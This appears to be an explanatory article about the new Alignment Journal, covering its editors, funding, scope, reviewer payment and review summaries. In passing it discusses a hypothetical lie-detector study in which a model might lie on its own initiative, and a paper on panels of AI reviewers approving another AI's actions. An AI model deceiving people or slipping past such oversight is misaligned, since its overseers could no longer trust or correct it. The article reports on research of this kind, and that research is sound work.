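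The founders hoped to take their first submissions in April at the earliest. They first invited selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and usually recruit an action editor to run each review. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the decision theorist Vanessa Kosoy, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, comment on strategy but don't normally handle papers.

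The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some money, and NTT Research provides in-kind support. Riedel wrote that funding from AI companies would probably create more risk of bias than it was worth, though he would consider personal donations from their employees. The journal will need firm conflict-of-interest rules even without company funding, because its two boards include company researchers such as Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Jacob Tsimerman of OpenAI.

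### A claim that outlives its experiments

The Alignment Journal invites papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were removed. The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument. Experiments are welcome if they support or test it.

A paper that passes this test still has to meet three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs must be right and arguments sound, and authors must put serious caveats where readers will see them, such as in the abstract.
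- **Insight.** The paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score isn't enough, but a paper that explains or combines existing ideas can qualify.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the "most valuable thing to read now".

Suppose the imaginary team that tested a lie detector on one model's statements about geography sent their paper to the Alignment Journal instead of TMLR. The editors would probably desk-reject it because it contributes nothing beyond results about that model and those statements. Narrowing the claim made the paper acceptable at TMLR, but it makes the paper less suitable for the Alignment Journal.

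The team could look for a more general claim. In their data, the model made false statements only when told to, so a classifier could do well on their test by detecting either lies or obedience to an instruction to lie. A classifier that detected obedience would miss every lie that a model told on its own initiative. So high accuracy on requested lies can't show that a detector works on other lies, whatever the model or subject. That claim passes the deletion test, and the experiment becomes an illustration of it.

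On correctness, a reviewer might want the abstract to state that the argument shows only that the data can't distinguish the two classifiers, not that this team's classifier learned the wrong thing. The paper does well on insight because it explains why a whole class of tests is uninformative. It would have most trouble with value, because statisticians already know that nobody can separate the effects of two things that always occur together, and people who build lie detectors may know it too. The team would have a better chance if they could also prove which extra examples would distinguish the two classifiers, since someone designing a detector could use that result immediately.

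*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the four papers under review at the Alignment Journal in October, contains a real example of a claim that would survive. It gives the conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even if no reviewer fully shares the user's goals. Suppose the user cares equally about saving money and protecting data, while one reviewer cares only about money and the other only about data. If each reviewer approves only actions that serve its own goal, any action both approve benefits the user.

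The theorem also covers panels that can overrule some objections. In this example, the user would need two reviewers of each kind to overrule one objection safely, so that both goals would still have a defender if any one reviewer dropped out. The paper includes experiments on existing models, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

### What the editors turn away

The journal publishes a list of common reasons for desk rejection. For most of them, it also indicates what would make the paper eligible.

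| Type of paper | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Reports of what researchers found inside a model | A formal claim about what such findings can establish |
| Tests of what models can do or tend to do | A theoretical or conceptual advance |
| Attacks and defences | Engagement with theory |
| Training techniques judged mainly by performance | A principled basis |
| Research agendas and position essays | A strong technical or conceptual contribution |
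| Surveys | Deep synthesis |
| Benchmarks and datasets | No exception listed |

This list would exclude much of the safety research that other new venues publish, such as the training methods, attacks and defences that dominate TMLR's safety papers. *Risks from Learned Optimization* would fit much better because it defines new concepts and argues from them without relying on any particular model.

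For now, the editors are also unlikely to review work on governance, the ethics and social effects of AI, or security engineering, though they may later. That would exclude some of the main safety subjects of ICML's position-paper track. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about economies and states, might well be out of scope even though one of its authors is a senior editor. Riedel's practical reason for such limits is that a journal can only review a subject well if it has a good editor for it.

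The Alignment Journal explicitly welcomes negative results. Its examples include impossibility theorems, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. The last category could help people with long projects, such as a researcher who spends two years trying to define deception mathematically and finds that every definition counts ordinary politeness as deception. That work would be hard to fit into the format of a four-page workshop paper about a disappointing experiment, but the journal might accept it.

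The Alignment Journal gives less encouragement to experimental failures. Its organisers said, in reply to comments on their first announcement, that they did not yet plan to take replications of experiments. Riedel also gave low priority to accepting studies before their results are known, because he thought conceptual work was less vulnerable to publication bias. Another commenter said that people had accused safety researchers of reporting only the most alarming failures of AI models. Riedel agreed that selective reporting was a problem but thought compulsory preregistration was too cumbersome for exploratory research.

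### Correct, but worth reading now?

TMLR requires only that a paper be sound and of interest to some readers, whereas the Alignment Journal makes authors compete for readers' time. This could help researchers, who can't read every correct paper.

The journal asks reviewers whether they or their colleagues should read a paper now, which is easier to judge than how often it will be cited in seven years. This helps answer the obvious objection that reviewers are bad at predicting which papers will matter. The words "at least some" also make room for papers on small subjects. If only five people work on a theory of how agents should reason about themselves, a paper that those five urgently need could qualify.

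The word "now" is harder to apply to long-horizon work. The journal says it is not enough that a paper could be useful to someone at some time, yet it especially wants theories that might apply to future superintelligent systems, which may have no practical use for ten years. The editors could count other theorists as the readers who need such a theory now, but authors can't be sure they will until the journal publishes some decisions.

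In other ways the journal suits long projects well. Authors can submit at any time and in any format. They can also submit a substantially extended version of a conference paper, which TMLR doesn't allow. A team could publish early results at conferences for their CVs and still publish the full account in the journal. The extension has to contain something new, such as further theorems or a significant new analysis. Proofs left out of the conference version don't count.

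### Paying reviewers

In April 2026 the Alignment Journal outlined plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible formula, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, or twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The journal now confirms on its homepage that it pays reviewers and gives a bonus for early reviews, but it doesn't list the rates there.

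The founders consider roughly $3,000 per paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, a journal reviewing 100 papers a year would spend $300,000. ICML would have needed about $74 million for its 2026 submissions, so the scheme is only practical for a small venue or one with very rich donors.

Paying reviewers by the page could give editors with limited budgets a reason to prefer short papers. An ordinary review of a 40-page paper would cost $900 before any bonus, three times as much as one of a 10-page paper. The founders recognise this and think it can be appropriate because long papers take more work to review, but a conceptual paper may need the extra pages to answer objections. Some suitable reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students, can't accept payment, so the journal plans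 to let them direct the money to a charity.

There is still little evidence that payment works. ODYSSEY offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer follow-up questions after the conference, so the deadline may have motivated them more than the money did. In October the journal's four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Submissions had only just opened to everyone, so that may soon improve.

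The journal may recruit reviewers with unusual expertise more easily than a conference can. It lists papers under review on its homepage, where anyone can volunteer to review one, and editors then judge whether the volunteer is qualified. The philosopher who couldn't serve as a qualified reviewer at ICLR could review a paper on decision theory for the journal.

### Publishing the reviewer's view

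Each accepted paper will come with a second abstract, written by a reviewer. The founders first called it a "reviewer abstract" and now call it a review summary. It describes the paper's contributions and weaknesses, how the paper relates to earlier work, and who should read it. ODYSSEY suggested a length of 150 to 500 words and instructed reviewers to describe specific faults instead of giving an overall verdict.

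One of the ODYSSEY papers, Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, is about when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would not want to rewrite itself. In his abstract, Demski places the paper in a line of earlier attempts at this problem. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the paper's definition of a "fair" decision problem might be the more significant contribution. He also warned that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. A newcomer could not easily have learned any of Herrmann's points from the abstract.

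For a contested argument like the one that scored 9, 9 and 2, a summary could explain why the third reviewer rejected the premise, so the editor could publish the paper without ignoring the objection. But authors can withdraw a paper if they can't agree on the summary's wording, which gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism. ODYSSEY's organisers expected conflict over the summaries and saw very little. That is encouraging, but the reviewers may have been too polite.

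Reviewers will be anonymous during review, and the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. Authors are not anonymous, because they must first post a named preprint on arXiv or a similar server. The journal makes exceptions for papers ineligible for the server, such as unreviewed position papers on arXiv. The founders think hiding authors' names has become hopeless now that preprints are common and AI can guess who wrote a text. They may be right, but without anonymity junior authors may get harsher reviews, as they did in the experiment Kuhle cites. In a field as small as alignment, reviewers will often know the author personally.

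### Should alignment have its own journal?

The best argument for a separate journal is that its editors can choose reviewers who understand the subject. The journal also gives authors a permanent, citable version of their work, which a forum post lacks, and promises to keep accepted papers online even if it closes. Its founders also say that people who explain AI risk to the public prefer to cite peer-reviewed research.

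The main danger is isolation, because mainstream machine learning researchers could ignore a specialist journal more easily than a paper at ICML, and alignment researchers might end up reviewing only each other's work. The founders want to prevent this by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring fields. The senior editors include professors from MIT, Stanford and University College London. A commenter on the Alignment Journal announcement thought it read as if addressed to LessWrong, with phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" that could put off other academics. The organisers replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional language.

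They could have put the same effort into an existing venue, for instance by recruiting more action editors who know alignment for TMLR. Authors would have had an established journal's readers and database listings from the start. But TMLR's editors would still have had to decide whether a careful verbal argument counts as rigorous evidence, a question the new journal's scope already settles.

The journal's willingness to publish verbal arguments is less certain. When a commenter asked about very abstract and speculative philosophy, Riedel replied that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". He also said there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that actually matters. The published scope includes moral philosophy and decision theory, but three of the first four papers under review present mathematical results. The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature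 Review*, examines the limitations of more than 20 proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Four papers are too few to show whether the journal has a policy of favoring mathematics, but a journal that needs respect from technical fields has a reason to start there.

Low prestige is a more immediate problem for authors. A paper in the Alignment Journal can't appear at ICML or in another journal later, so a doctoral student who publishes there gives up the chance to list the paper under a better-known venue on a CV. Even TMLR, with its close ties to an established journal, waited almost three years for Scopus to approve it. The Alignment Journal plans to give awards to its best papers, but its founders doubted, in a post about AI tools, that a new journal's badges for reviewers would carry much weight. The same may be true of its awards to authors at first. Researchers with secure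 jobs can take the risk more easily, and the journal probably needs some of them to publish there first.

Some safety researchers doubt that formal review is worth the wait. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier forum proposal, had several physics publications and recalled that the only useful feedback from peer review had been about a typo. The Alignment Journal's founders aim to get more thorough reviews by paying reviewers and matching them better to papers. They also hope to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, though they don't expect to manage it at first. At TMLR, a decision alone typically takes about three months.

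AI could save some of that time. The AAAI conference produced an AI-written review for each of 22,977 submissions within a day, for less than a dollar per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors, but the AI was weak at judging novelty and significance. The Alignment Journal plans to divide the work in roughly this way, with AI looking for checkable mistakes before an editor sends a paper out for review and people judging its insight and value. Reviewers would see an AI report only after writing their own, so that it doesn't shape their first impression.

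The journal also intends to let authors and reviewers use AI freely. The NeurIPS position-paper track, which Lazar co-chaired in 2026, instead required people to write most of each paper. At the journal, a high score from an AI detector would lead an editor to look more closely at a paper but would not be grounds for rejection. This approach is easier for a journal with a handful of submissions than for a track with almost 1,000.

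Slow review would do less harm here than at a venue that kept papers private. Every submission is public as a preprint, so other researchers can use it or argue about it on the forums while the reviewers work. The author still has to wait for a publication to show an employer, and a month's delay matters much more to someone applying for jobs that spring than to someone who has spent three years on the paper.
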